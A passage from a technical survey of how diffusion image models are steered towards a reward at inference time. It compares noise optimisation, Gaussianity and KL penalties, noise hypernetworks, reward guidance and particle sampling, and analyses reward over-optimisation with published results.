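An experiment on small molecules gives better evidence about drift, because we can check whether each atom has the right number of bonds. The base model produced stable molecules 88 per cent of the time. In searches for molecules with three target properties, trust regions cut the average error from 1.21 to 0.39, and 86 per cent of the molecules were stable. OC-Flow cut the error only to 0.83, and stability fell to 68 per cent even with its own regularisation.

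The spectral evolution search of Ye and colleagues changes only the broad patterns in the noise. It uses a wavelet transform to separate them from the fine detail, which it keeps fixed. For SDXL, this leaves 256 of the 65,536 numbers to search over, each controlling the average level of a 16 × 16 square. The search draws ten candidate sets of these numbers from a Gaussian, fits a new Gaussian to the best five sets found so far, and repeats.

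Only the first ten candidates are exact random draws. In later rounds the fitted mean moves away from zero and the variance shrinks. The frozen fine detail keeps the whole vector close to an ordinary draw. Doubling all 256 numbers being searched would lengthen the vector by just 0.6 per cent, but it would quadruple the power of the broadest patterns, which influence the image most. Ye and colleagues argue that freezing fine detail effectively rules out off-distribution hacking, but their argument applies only to hacking through fine detail. A reward such as brightness could still push the broad patterns too far.

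With 200 images per prompt, the search raised SDXL's Aesthetic Score from 5.22 to 6.55, compared with 6.35 for best-of-$n$. Best-of-$n$ levelled off after about 200 images, while the evolutionary search was still improving at 1,000. Without the restriction, the same algorithm searched all the noise and reached only 5.96, which is worse than best-of-$n$.

### Selection with a flawed reward

Even the strictest of these methods can exploit a flawed reward. Suppose that 5 per cent of a model's ordinary images contain an extra limb, and that the reward model scores each of them above every sound image. The best of 50 draws has an extra limb whenever at least one of the 50 does, which happens with probability

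$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92 .$$

The defect rate has risen from 5 to 92 per cent, even though every noise vector was a genuine draw and the KL divergence is at most 2.93 nats. Knowing that the rate can increase at most $n$-fold is reassuring only for defects that are very rare initially.

Schweiger and colleagues show that images from their own search can score highly on ImageReward or HPSv2 but miss the central idea of the prompt. Dai and colleagues compared searches on FLUX that differed only in the reward. Optimising CLIP similarity instead of ImageReward raised the CLIP score from 0.296 to 0.318 but lowered ImageReward from 1.47 to 1.25 and GenEval from 0.754 to 0.734.

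## How can typical noise still produce a bad sample?

The typical set holds nearly all the probability, but it contains many small subsets that random sampling would almost never hit. An optimiser can find a vector in one of these subsets that satisfies every Gaussianity penalty and still gives a bad image.

### A rare vector with ordinary statistics

Suppose that the reward rises along one fixed direction in noise space, given by a unit vector $u$. Let $z$ be starting noise for Stable Diffusion v1.5, with 16,384 entries, a norm of 128 and no component along $u$. Turning $z$ by an angle $\theta$ towards $u$ gives

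$$z' = \cos\theta\; z + 128\,\sin\theta\; u .$$

The norm stays at exactly 128. At about 9 degrees, the component along $u$ is 20. In a random draw, the component along any direction fixed in advance is a standard Gaussian number, so the chance of 20 or more is about

$$\frac{e^{-200}}{20\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 3\times10^{-89}.$$

The best of a million random draws would typically reach about 5.

Whether a penalty can detect this depends on what $u$ looks like. If $u$ resembles noise, for example because it is a random draw $w$ scaled down to length 1, then $z'$ is about $0.988\,z + 0.156\,w$. Local searches use the same kind of mixture to keep the noise Gaussian. Each entry changes by only about 0.16, and the covariance and spectrum stay within their usual variation. To tell $z'$ from an ordinary draw, a test would have to use $u$, which depends on the base model, the prompt and the reward,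 and a general penalty on the noise uses none of these.

If $u$ were a single smooth wave, the same turn would raise the power at that frequency from about 1 to about 400, and a spectral check without shuffling could detect it. The penalties therefore limit gains that come from a few frequencies but allow gains spread thinly over the whole vector.

Some methods, such as Hwang and Sung's projection, spread the change deliberately. *NoiseTilt* (2026) whitens the reward gradient, which gives it Gaussian statistics and removes correlations between positions, then adds it through the sampler's noise term. The noise statistics also don't limit the turn to 9 degrees. At 90 degrees the vector is just $w$ rescaled, which still looks like a random draw.

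### How rare a large gain must be

Real rewards are not linear, but a similar result holds whenever the reward cannot change too steeply. Let $F(z) = r(M(z))$, and suppose that moving the noise by a distance $\delta$ changes $F$ by at most $L\delta$. Such a function is called $L$-Lipschitz. For standard Gaussian noise in any number of dimensions,

$$\Pr\big(F(z) - \mathbb{E}F \ge s\big) \le e^{-s^2/(2L^2)} .$$

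*Evolution of Gaussian Concentration Bounds under Diffusions* (2019) uses a bound on an exponential average, which for the standard Gaussian reads

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda(F-\mathbb{E}F)} \le e^{\lambda^2L^2/2} .$$

Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by $e^{\lambda^2L^2/2-\lambda s}$, which is smallest at $\lambda = s/L^2$. For the linear reward above, the bound for a gain of $20L$ is $e^{-200}$, about 50 times the exact probability.

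A gain that is large compared with $L$ is therefore always rare under random sampling, even if the noise looks typical, but rarity alone does not make an image bad.

In practice, nobody knows $L$. It can't be smaller than the reward's standard deviation, which is roughly 0.4 points for the Aesthetic Score on Stable Diffusion v1.5. If $L$ were 0.4, the bound would agree with the earlier estimate of how rare Tang and colleagues' 3.2-point gain is. If $L$ were 2, the bound would be 27 per cent, which is almost uninformative.

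Ghane, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Universality for Diffusion Models*, prove a related bound for the finished images. They assume that every sampling step is a contraction, meaning that it never moves two inputs further apart, except with a probability of at most $c_1e^{-c_2d}$. For an $L_f$-Lipschitz function $f$ of the image $x$ and a sampler with $N$ steps, they obtain

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|>s\big) \le 2e^{-s^2/(2L_f^2)} + 2Nc_1e^{-c_2d}.$$

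They could not prove the assumption. As partial support, they report that the norm of the partly denoised image fell at every step in 10,240 runs of a small image model. But a step can reduce every image's norm and still move two similar images further apart. The printed exponent is also correct only for starting noise of unit variance, while their model starts from noise with a standard deviation of 80. Correcting for this divides the exponent by 6,400 and makes the bound nearly useless for that model.

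### Rare defects are never far away

The Lipschitz bound also shows how little the noise has to move. Let $B$ be the set of noise vectors that pass every chosen test but produce a particular defect, and let $f(z)$ be the distance from $z$ to $B$. This distance is 1-Lipschitz, because moving $z$ by some amount changes its distance to $B$ by at most that amount. Call its average $D$. Since $f$ is zero on $B$, landing in $B$ means falling $D$ below the average, so $\Pr(B) \le e^{-D^2/2}$ and

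$$D \le \sqrt{2\log\frac{1}{\Pr(B)}} .$$

For 16,384 entries this gives:

| Chance of the defect in a random draw | Average distance, at most | Typical change per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| 1 in a trillion | 7.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 20.2 | 0.16 |

Two independent noise vectors are about 181 units apart. If a defect appears in one in a trillion randomly sampled images, the nearest noise vector that produces it is, on average, within 7.4 units of a random starting point, wherever the faulty vectors lie. A search won't necessarily go there, but a reward that favours the defect may supply the gradient that leads to it.

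Typical-looking noise can produce bad images because the tests miss a fault in the noise, because the model does not follow the prompt, or because the reward is higher for bad images among ordinary ones. These failures need different remedies.

### Noise faults that the tests miss

In *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search*, Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues (2023) used gradients to search for noise that makes a model fail. They perturbed random starting noise until a group of image classifiers no longer detected the object named in the prompt. Human annotators confirmed that 80.7 per cent of the results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were true failures of the generator, and the rest were mistakes by the classifiers.

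Liu and colleagues then checked the noise against limits on its mean and variance, and used the Shapiro–Wilk test to compare the distribution of its entries with a bell curve. These checks flagged only 12.7 per cent of the successful vectors. Some unflagged vectors produced distorted images whatever the prompt. A standard adversarial attack did much worse. Annotators confirmed 12.5 per cent of its results, and the checks flagged 75 per cent of its noise.

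However, the checks were weak. They ignored the positions of the entries, so the noise may have contained a spatial pattern that a spectral penalty would detect. They also allowed a mean of up to 0.05, which is more than six standard deviations for the mean of 16,384 entries. Liu and colleagues also found similar distorted images with purely random noise, which is better evidence and shows that some faulty regions lie within the normal range.

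Adding more tests can't detect every hidden pattern in the noise. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, hide a message in the starting noise using a pseudorandom error-correcting code. As *Reject and Report* (2026) explains, the code sets the sign of each entry, while the sizes are random. Without the secret key, no efficient program can distinguish this noise from a Gaussian draw, even though the hidden message can be up to 2,500 bits long.

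Yet the watermark does not harm the images. Generating an image and scoring its quality is an efficient test of the noise, so if watermarked noise gave measurably worse images, that test would reveal the watermark. By the same reasoning, noise that reliably gives measurably bad images must fail at least one efficient test, but that test may have to include the base model, which the Gaussianity penalties do not.

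### Ordinary images that ignore the prompt

A Gaussianity penalty depends on the noise vector but not on the prompt. If the user asks for a black duck and the vector produces a realistic white one, the mismatch doesn't change the penalty. The penalty can help only when the noise also becomes statistically unusual as it is optimised towards the wrong image.

Text-to-image models sometimes ignore the prompt even without any optimisation. Liu and colleagues generated images from random noise and simple prompts for five kinds of object that their search had shown to be fragile. The proportion of images unrelated to the prompt was 9.2 per cent for Stable Diffusion v1.5, 2.7 per cent for version 2.1 and 50.5 per cent for GLIDE, an older model. Many of these failures were natural-looking pictures of a suitable background without the object.

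The direct remedy is to include the prompt in the objective, for example by adding a score for how well the image matches it.

### Rewards that mislead within the normal range

The cleanest evidence for flaws in the reward itself comes from random search, where every candidate is a genuine Gaussian draw. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, ran such a search with FLUX on 200 varied prompts, with enough computation for 96 images per prompt. The grader in the last column is Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that rated the images from 0 to 100 on several qualities:

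| Score used to choose the image | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Choosing images by the Aesthetic Score slightly weakened their match to the prompt, and choosing by the CLIP score slightly lowered the Aesthetic Score. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. The grader still rated the selected images higher on average. On a separate set of prompts that test specific details, choosing by the Aesthetic Score lowered texture accuracy from 0.629 to 0.583. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes the same trade-off between visual appeal and matching the prompt's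 details for another family of image generators.

Combining the three scores gave the highest grade in the table. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise recommends optimising several rewards together. In its retraining experiments, a KL penalty mainly slowed the rise in reward. Runs with and without the penalty showed similar kinds of hacking once they reached similar rewards.

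### MIRA's case against noise penalties

Zhai and colleagues conclude that a penalty should act on the images instead of the noise. Their method, MIRA, is based on the proposition that closeness in noise space does not imply closeness in the distribution of images. They illustrate this with images that differ markedly after tiny changes to the starting noise.

Their proof uses a one-dimensional sampler that multiplies its input by a constant $\theta$ at each of $T$ steps and adds fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$ then lead to Gaussian distributions with

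$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2 .$$

The factor in front can be arbitrarily large if $\theta$ is large enough. But for any given sampler, the divergence falls to zero as the starting values approach each other. The proof also assumes that $|\theta| > 1$, so that every step expands its input. With $\theta = 1.1$, a sampler would enlarge its starting value by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps, which no working image model does. Ghane and colleagues instead assume that every step contracts its input. The example pictures therefore support the proposition better than the proof does.

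More importantly, the proposition does not address what Tang and colleagues do. Zhai and colleagues describe the earlier method as limiting the size of noise updates, but probability regularisation penalises unusual statistics and does not measure distance from the starting noise. Two random draws 181 units apart both have almost no penalty. Zhai and colleagues are nevertheless right that penalties on noise statistics are insufficient, because of vectors like $z'$. (A useful bound does exist for whole distributions of noise vectors, as opposed to single ones.)

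### What MIRA's penalty measures

Let $z_0$ be the original noise and $p(x\,|\,z)$ the distribution of images that start from $z$, with the sampler's later noise still random. Zhai and colleagues want to maximise

$$r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x\,|\,z)\,\|\,p(x\,|\,z_0)\big).$$

This compares the new images with those from one starting noise, so it would also penalise a move to a different but equally good picture. In their experiments, Zhai and colleagues also optimise the later noise. Each noise vector then gives exactly one image, and the KL divergence between two different single images is infinite.

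In practice they replace the divergence with an approximation. They first note that the divergence between the finished images is at most the divergence between the entire denoising paths. They then estimate the latter from the score $s$, the gradient of the log density:

$$S_0 - S = \sum_t\sigma_t^2\|s(x_t\,|\,z_0)\|^2-\sum_t\sigma_t^2\|s(x_t\,|\,z)\|^2 .$$

The program computes $S_0$ once, from the original noise, and recomputes $S$ at every update. It minimises $-r + \beta(S_0-S)$.

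A KL divergence can never be negative, but this difference is negative whenever $S$ exceeds $S_0$. Zhai and colleagues attribute small negative values in their measurements to sampling variance, though the formula allows them even without sampling error. Because $S_0$ is constant, it does not affect the gradient, so the penalty only pushes $S$ upwards and does not pull the noise back towards $z_0$.

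The derivation also causes a problem because it treats each sampling step as a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and takes the score to be $-(x_t-\mu)/\sigma_t^2$. Since $x_t-\mu$ is the fresh noise multiplied by $\sigma_t$, each term $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ is the squared length of the noise added at that step. On this reading, MIRA's image penalty is a noise penalty that favours longer noise. If the later noise stayed random, the difference would average zero for every $z$, however much the images changed.

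When only the starting noise changes, the divergence between the paths has a simple exact form. All later steps follow the same rule, so only the first step matters, and

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu(z)-\mu(z_0)\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the mean after the first step and $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise added there. This is never negative. A program that takes the score from the denoiser's output instead would compute something different from the derivation, and might still restrain the search usefully. MIRA's experiments therefore have to stand on their own, without the KL interpretation.

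### How far the images moved

Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA with Tang and colleagues' penalised method on Stable Diffusion v1.5, using 45 animal prompts and 50 optimisation steps. Drift from the base model, as measured by Zhai and colleagues' surrogate, grew steadily with the penalised method and stayed near zero with MIRA. This is weak evidence that MIRA drifts less, because MIRA optimises the surrogate directly.

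They also measured CMMD, which compares the distributions of CLIP vectors in two sets of images and is zero when the distributions match. Against 900 ordinary images for the same prompts, the penalised method scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063. This measure is independent of the surrogate, and it shows that penalised noise can still move the images far from the base model's normal output. As with held-out rewards, though, the figures mean little without the gain in the optimised reward:

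| Reward | Ordinary generation | Penalised noise optimisation | MIRA | Comparisons won by MIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.37 | 9.04 | 5.65 | 80.0% |
| Brightness | −0.12 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 77.8% |
| Darkness | 0.09 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 64.4% |

The last column shows which of the two optimised images GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, chose. On the Aesthetic Score, MIRA gained 0.28 points in five minutes, less than the 0.74 that the best of 50 random draws gained in under two minutes. GPT-4o was therefore comparing slightly changed images with heavily optimised ones. A fairer test would have stopped the penalised method after about a minute, when the runs by Tang and colleagues had reached a score similar to MIRA's.

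The brightness and darkness results are more convincing, because MIRA achieved about 85 per cent of the other method's gain and GPT-4o still preferred its images. However, GPT-4o was instructed to favour natural lighting and avoid entirely black or white images, criteria that penalise the usual results of optimising these rewards too far.

Zhai and colleagues also extended MIRA to rewards without a gradient. This version optimises two noise vectors at once and learns from which of the two images scores higher. In two selected examples where small JPEG files were rewarded, Tang and colleagues' method produced nearly blank images, while MIRA's version kept the blue pig and the yellow rabbit that the prompts asked for.

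### What people preferred

One hundred anonymous volunteers chose the image they would rather receive, weighing beauty against faithfulness to the prompt. They could also express no preference, which counted as half a win for each method. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward on Stable Diffusion v1.5, MIRA won 80.3 per cent of the comparisons with penalised noise optimisation. The studies of noise penalties lacked this direct human judgement. The result shows that people can dislike images with very high scores even when a penalty constrains the noise statistics.

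On the larger model SDXL, MIRA's win rate against the same method was only 55.75 per cent. The reward had also changed to HPSv2, which takes the prompt into account, and the prompts were more varied, so the smaller margin may not be due to the model. Each study used at most 50 prompts, so a lead this small could also depend on the choice of prompts. On SDXL-Turbo, MIRA's win rate was 63.35 per cent against ReNO, which uses the norm penalty.

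Zhai and colleagues also compared MIRA with DAS, a particle method that denoises several candidates in parallel and favours the more promising ones along the way. With equal running time and GPT-4o as the judge, MIRA won only 37.8 per cent of the comparisons on the Aesthetic Score. It won 77.8 per cent on darkness and 80 per cent on brightness, where the best images are so unusual that a handful of candidates is unlikely to include one. DAS needed 23.9 gigabytes of memory, and MIRA needed about 9.

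## How does penalising one sample differ from penalising the whole distribution?

A Gaussianity penalty applies to one noise vector at a time, while a KL penalty applies to the whole distribution of vectors or images that a method produces from different random seeds. The difference matters because the Gaussianity penalty can be low even when every seed produces the same vector, as long as that vector looks random.

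### Deriving the tilted distribution

Suppose that a method turns random seeds into noise vectors with distribution $q$, and write $\mathcal N$ for the standard Gaussian. With a KL penalty, the aim is to maximise

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[r(M(z))] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathcal N).$$

The KL divergence is an average over $q$, so both terms fit under one average:

$$J(q) = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{\mathcal N(z)\,e^{r(M(z))/\lambda}}\right].$$

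The denominator integrates to $Z = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N}[e^{r(M(z))/\lambda}]$. Dividing by $Z$ turns it into a probability density, $q^*(z) = \mathcal N(z)\,e^{r(M(z))/\lambda}/Z$, and the objective becomes

$$J(q) = \lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last term vanishes only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the only optimum. Feeding its samples through $M$ gives the tilted distribution of images. Wenpin Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, states the same solution for images, on the condition that $Z$ is finite. (This is not the Tang of probability regularisation.)

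To compare the methods in one dimension, suppose the base model produces numbers $x$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.5, the reward is $-(x-2.5)^2$, and $\lambda = 1/3$. The tilted density is proportional to $e^{-x^2-3(x-2.5)^2}$, which is a Gaussian with mean 1.875 and variance 0.125. The mean moves three quarters of the way to the reward's peak, and the standard deviation halves.

### The missing entropy

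Writing out the KL divergence from a Gaussian shows what a penalty on one vector leaves out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathcal N) = -H(q) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\|z\|^2 + \tfrac d2\log 2\pi .$$

Here $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, which increases as $q$ spreads its samples more widely. The log-density penalty keeps the squared length and drops the entropy. In the one-dimensional example, a search with that penalty and the same $\lambda$ moves every seed to 1.875, which is the mean of the tilted distribution, but the samples have no spread.

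Better Gaussianity penalties do not restore the entropy. For any penalty $\mathcal L$ on single vectors, the average objective is $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}[r(M(z)) - \lambda\mathcal L(z)]$, and putting all the probability on the best vector maximises it. Suppose the reward is $g\,u^\top z$, which rises linearly along a unit direction $u$. The tilted distribution is a Gaussian whose mean has moved by $g/\lambda$ along $u$ and whose variance is unchanged in every direction. By contrast, a search that penalises only departures from the norm 128 would eventually turn every seed into a multiple of $u$ with a length near 128.

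In practice, different seeds usually give different images because gradient ascent stops at a nearby optimum or reaches its step limit. This variety comes from the starting points and the stopping time, and the penalty does not help preserve it.

### From noise to images

Zhai and colleagues objected that two nearby noise vectors can give very different images. For whole distributions, however, closeness in the noise does guarantee closeness in the images. Let $q_x$ be the distribution of images that $M$ makes from noise with distribution $q$. Because $z$ determines the image, the KL divergence for the pair $(z,x)$ is the same as for $z$ alone. Splitting the pair the other way, into the image and then the noise that produced it, gives

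$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\mathcal N) = \mathrm{KL}(q_x\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q_x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(z\,|\,x)\big)\Big].$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the images diverge from the base model by at most as much as the noise diverges from a Gaussian. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for any $M$, however steep or irregular. For the tilted noise $q^*$ the last term is zero, because the reward depends only on the image, so tilting by it does not change the relative frequency of the noise vectors that produce each image.

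The inequality gives no protection when a search produces a single vector. A distribution concentrated on one point has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian, so the upper limit is infinite, even if the vector passes every test Tang and colleagues apply.

Applied to a single event, the same inequality gives the minimum KL divergence required to reach a given reward. Tang and colleagues reached an average Aesthetic Score of 8.59. By the rough Gaussian estimate, a score that high occurs less than once in $10^{14}$ random draws. A method whose images all reach it must therefore have a KL divergence of at least $\log 10^{14}$, or about 32 nats, whatever penalty it uses. Choosing the best of 50 random draws gives a KL divergence of less than 3 nats.

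A modest KL divergence still leaves room for rare defects. Let a defect have probability $\varepsilon$ under the base model and $\pi$ after optimisation. The divergence must be at least

$$\pi\log\frac{\pi}{\varepsilon} + (1-\pi)\log\frac{1-\pi}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

With a budget of 4.5 nats, a defect that normally appears in one image in a million could appear in up to 37 per cent of images.

### Noise Hypernetworks

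*Noise Hypernetworks* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) uses the data-processing inequality to justify training a network to adjust the noise. The network $f$ takes a random noise draw $z$ and the prompt and outputs a change to $z$. The frozen one-step generator then makes an image from $z + f(z)$. After training, each image needs one extra network pass instead of a new search.

If $z + f(z)$ is invertible, the change-of-variables formula gives the KL divergence of the adjusted noise exactly:

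$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N}\left[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\,J - \log|\det(I+J)|\right],$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The determinant takes too much computation, so Eyring and colleagues drop the last two terms and train with

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N}\left[\tfrac12\|f(z)\|^2 - r\big(M(z+f(z))\big)\right].$$

The paper proves that the error from doing so is at most $d\,(-\log(1-L)-L)$ if the change in $f$ between any two inputs is at most $L$ times the distance between them, with $L < 1$. It calls this error negligible for small $L$, but the bound grows with the dimension $d$. For FLUX, where $d$ is 65,536, $L = 0.1$ allows an error of 351 nats. Training doesn't limit $L$, although $f$ starts at zero and the penalty discourages large changes.

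The simplified objective no longer contains an entropy term, and it splits into a separate problem for each seed, which weighs the reward against the squared distance from that seed's starting point. If the network shifts every seed by 3 along a direction $u$, the exact KL divergence and the simplified penalty are both 4.5. If it instead sets the component along $u$ to exactly 3 for every seed, the exact divergence is infinite, because the noise has lost all its variation in that direction, but the simplified penalty rises only to 5. The penalty can therefore badly underestimate the divergence. When it does, the data-processing inequality no longer limits the drift to the penalty value reported during training. Pulling each seed back towards its own starting point still helps to keep the seeds apart.

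Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with a combination of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and the CLIP score, and tested the result on GenEval:

| Generator | Ordinary noise | Noise hypernetwork | Best of 50 | ReNO (noise optimisation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 | 0.72 | not given | 0.76 |

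The network achieves about half the gain of noise optimisation. It takes 0.3 seconds per image on SANA-Sprint, where ReNO takes 30.

Retraining SANA-Sprint itself on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67, and from 0.73 to 0.62 when it used four steps. This comparison favours adjusting the noise, but the retrained generator apparently had no penalty for deviating from the base model, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of adjusting the noise from the benefit of the penalty.

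Images for the same prompt also became somewhat more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.780 to 0.825 across 50 seeds for each of 553 prompts, on a scale where identical images score 1. The tilted distribution would also reduce variety, so this increase alone does not show that the missing entropy term caused harm.

### Why reward guidance overshoots

Reward guidance steers the sample during denoising instead of choosing the noise in advance. In theory it can produce the tilted distribution exactly. At each moment $s$ of the path from noise to image, the sampler adds a push in the direction of $\nabla\log h_s(x)$, where

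$$h_s(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(X)/\lambda}\,\big|\,x_s = x\big]$$

averages over all the finished samples $X$ that could develop from the current one. This requires a noise schedule under which the finished sample is independent of the starting noise.

Nobody can compute that average for an image model, so practical methods estimate it from a few random completions, often one. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this estimate alone causes over-optimisation, even with a perfect base model and a simple reward. With one completion, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the average push follows $\frac1\lambda\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r(X)\,|\,x_s=x]$. Wenpin Tang had suggested swapping the logarithm and the average in this way as a shortcut, and wrote that its accuracy was unclear.

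For a Gaussian base model and a quadratic reward, Dandapanthula and Boffi solve both versions exactly. Take a direction in which the base model has variance $\sigma^2$, and let $c = \sigma^2/\lambda$. The mean moves towards the reward's peak by these fractions of the distance:

$$\text{exact: } \frac{2c}{1+2c}, \qquad \text{one completion: } 2\sqrt c\,e^{-c}\int_0^{\sqrt c} e^{t^2}dt .$$

The variance becomes $\sigma^2/(1+2c)$ with exact guidance and $\sigma^2e^{-2c}$ with one completion, so it shrinks exponentially. In the one-dimensional example, which matches one direction of a test in their paper, $c = 1.5$:

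| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.71 | −6.75 | 0 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.88 | 0.35 | −0.52 | 3.8 |
| Guidance, one completion | 3.07 | 0.16 | −0.35 | 10.5 |
| Guidance, one completion, damped | 1.88 | 0.35 | −0.52 | 3.8 |
| Guidance through the deterministic sampler | 2.50 | 0.0009 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| Noise search with log-density penalty | 1.88 | 0 | −0.39 | ∞ |
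| Noise search without penalty | 2.50 | 0 | 0 | ∞ |

With one completion, the samples move past the reward's peak at 2.5. They gain 0.17 in reward over the tilted distribution but require nearly 7 extra nats. Guidance through the deterministic sampler computes the reward gradient at the point where the current sample would end up if it weren't steered further. This guidance doesn't overshoot, but it moves almost every seed to the same place, much as noise optimisation does.

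The damped version corrects the strength of the push. Let $v_s$ be the variance of the finished sample given the current one. In the Gaussian case, the exact push is smaller than the one-completion push by a factor of $1 + 2v_s/\lambda$, so replacing $\lambda$ with $\lambda + 2v_s$ removes the error. At the start of the example, $v_s$ is 0.5 and the uncorrected push is four times too strong. At the end, $v_s$ is zero and no correction is needed. The correction is exact only if the base model has the same variance in every direction, because each variance needs its own correction. For real images, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat the variance as a setting to tune.

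Using more completions helps only slowly. Going from one completion to $k$ provably moves the final samples by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, and increasing $k$ from 8 to 1,000 less than doubles that limit. The constant depends on the problem, so the limit alone doesn't determine how much 8 completions would help in a given case.

Guidance can also fail to shift probability between separate groups of samples. Suppose that the base model produces two equally common, well-separated groups, and that the reward is constant within each group but higher for one. The reward's gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so guidance with any finite number of completions leaves the split at 50:50. Picking the best of $n$ finished samples raises the better group's share to $1 - 2^{-n}$, but this need not match the tilted distribution. If the reward difference equals $\lambda$, the tilted distribution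 gives the better group 73 per cent, while picking the best of $n$ gives it 75 per cent for $n = 2$ and 99.6 per cent for $n = 8$.

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested a reward for blue images on FLUX, using a prompt about a fox. Ordinary guidance washed out the orange fur, while damped guidance turned the sweater and background blue and left the fur orange. They selected the pictures, four per setting, and tuned the damping for each prompt. Only one experiment reported averages. Its prompt asked for a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE", and its reward was a vision-language model's estimate of the sign's legibility. The average was 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with ordinary guidance and 0.83 with damped guidance. The difference between 0.78 and 0.83 is within the margin of error, but the drop to 0.63 shows that badly estimated guidance can lower the reward it is supposed to raise.

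### Rejection and particle sampling

If the reward has a known maximum $r_{\max}$, we can sample the tilted distribution exactly by drawing ordinary samples and accepting each with probability $e^{(r(x)-r_{\max})/\lambda}$ (Anil, Haque and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*). In the one-dimensional example, this accepts about one draw in 217. With ten independent directions of the same kind, it would accept about one in $217^{10}$, or roughly one in $10^{23}$.

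Particle samplers reduce this waste by selecting candidates during denoising. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) introduced DAS, the particle method that Zhai and colleagues compared with MIRA. DAS scores each candidate, or particle, by the reward of its predicted clean image $\hat x_0$. The reward's strength $\beta_t$ rises gradually from 0 at pure noise to $1/\lambda$ at the end, because early predictions are unreliable.

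At each step, the sampler shifts every particle along the gradient of its predicted reward. It then multiplies the particle's weight by

$$\frac{p(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t)}\;\exp\Big(\beta_{t-1}\,r(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})) - \beta_t\,r(\hat x_0(x_t))\Big),$$

where $p$ is the base model's probability for the step and $m$ the probability under the shifted step. From time to time it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. The ratio $p/m$ is what plain guidance lacks. A particle that the gradient has pushed somewhere the base model would rarely go loses weight, so errors in the push do not accumulate unchecked.

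*Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which adapts the method to steer away from unwanted content, explains that averages over the weighted particles converge to those of the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows. This guarantee does not hold with only a few particles, and one particle may end up with nearly all the weight. Kim and colleagues report that DAS matches or exceeds the rewards of fine-tuned models while preserving diversity and the scores on other rewards. Because the method targets the tilted distribution, it can still reproduce any flaw that gives ordinary images a higher reward.

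### Fine-tuning with a KL penalty

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights so that ordinary noise produces samples from approximately the tilted distribution. The KL divergence between the distributions of finished images is hard to compute because it requires likelihoods that diffusion models do not readily provide. A common substitute is the KL divergence between the distributions of entire denoising paths, which is easy to compute because each step is Gaussian. By the data-processing inequality, it is an upper bound on the divergence between finished images, because the finished image is part of the path.

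With this substitute, if the finished image depends on the starting noise, reaching the tilted distribution also requires changing the distribution of that noise, which most fine-tuning methods leave Gaussian. Wenpin Tang's solution optimises the noise distribution as well as the generation process. In the Gaussian case, Dandapanthula and Boffi find that ignoring the dependence on starting noise moves the mean too little and leaves the variance too large, which partly offsets the overshoot from using one completion.

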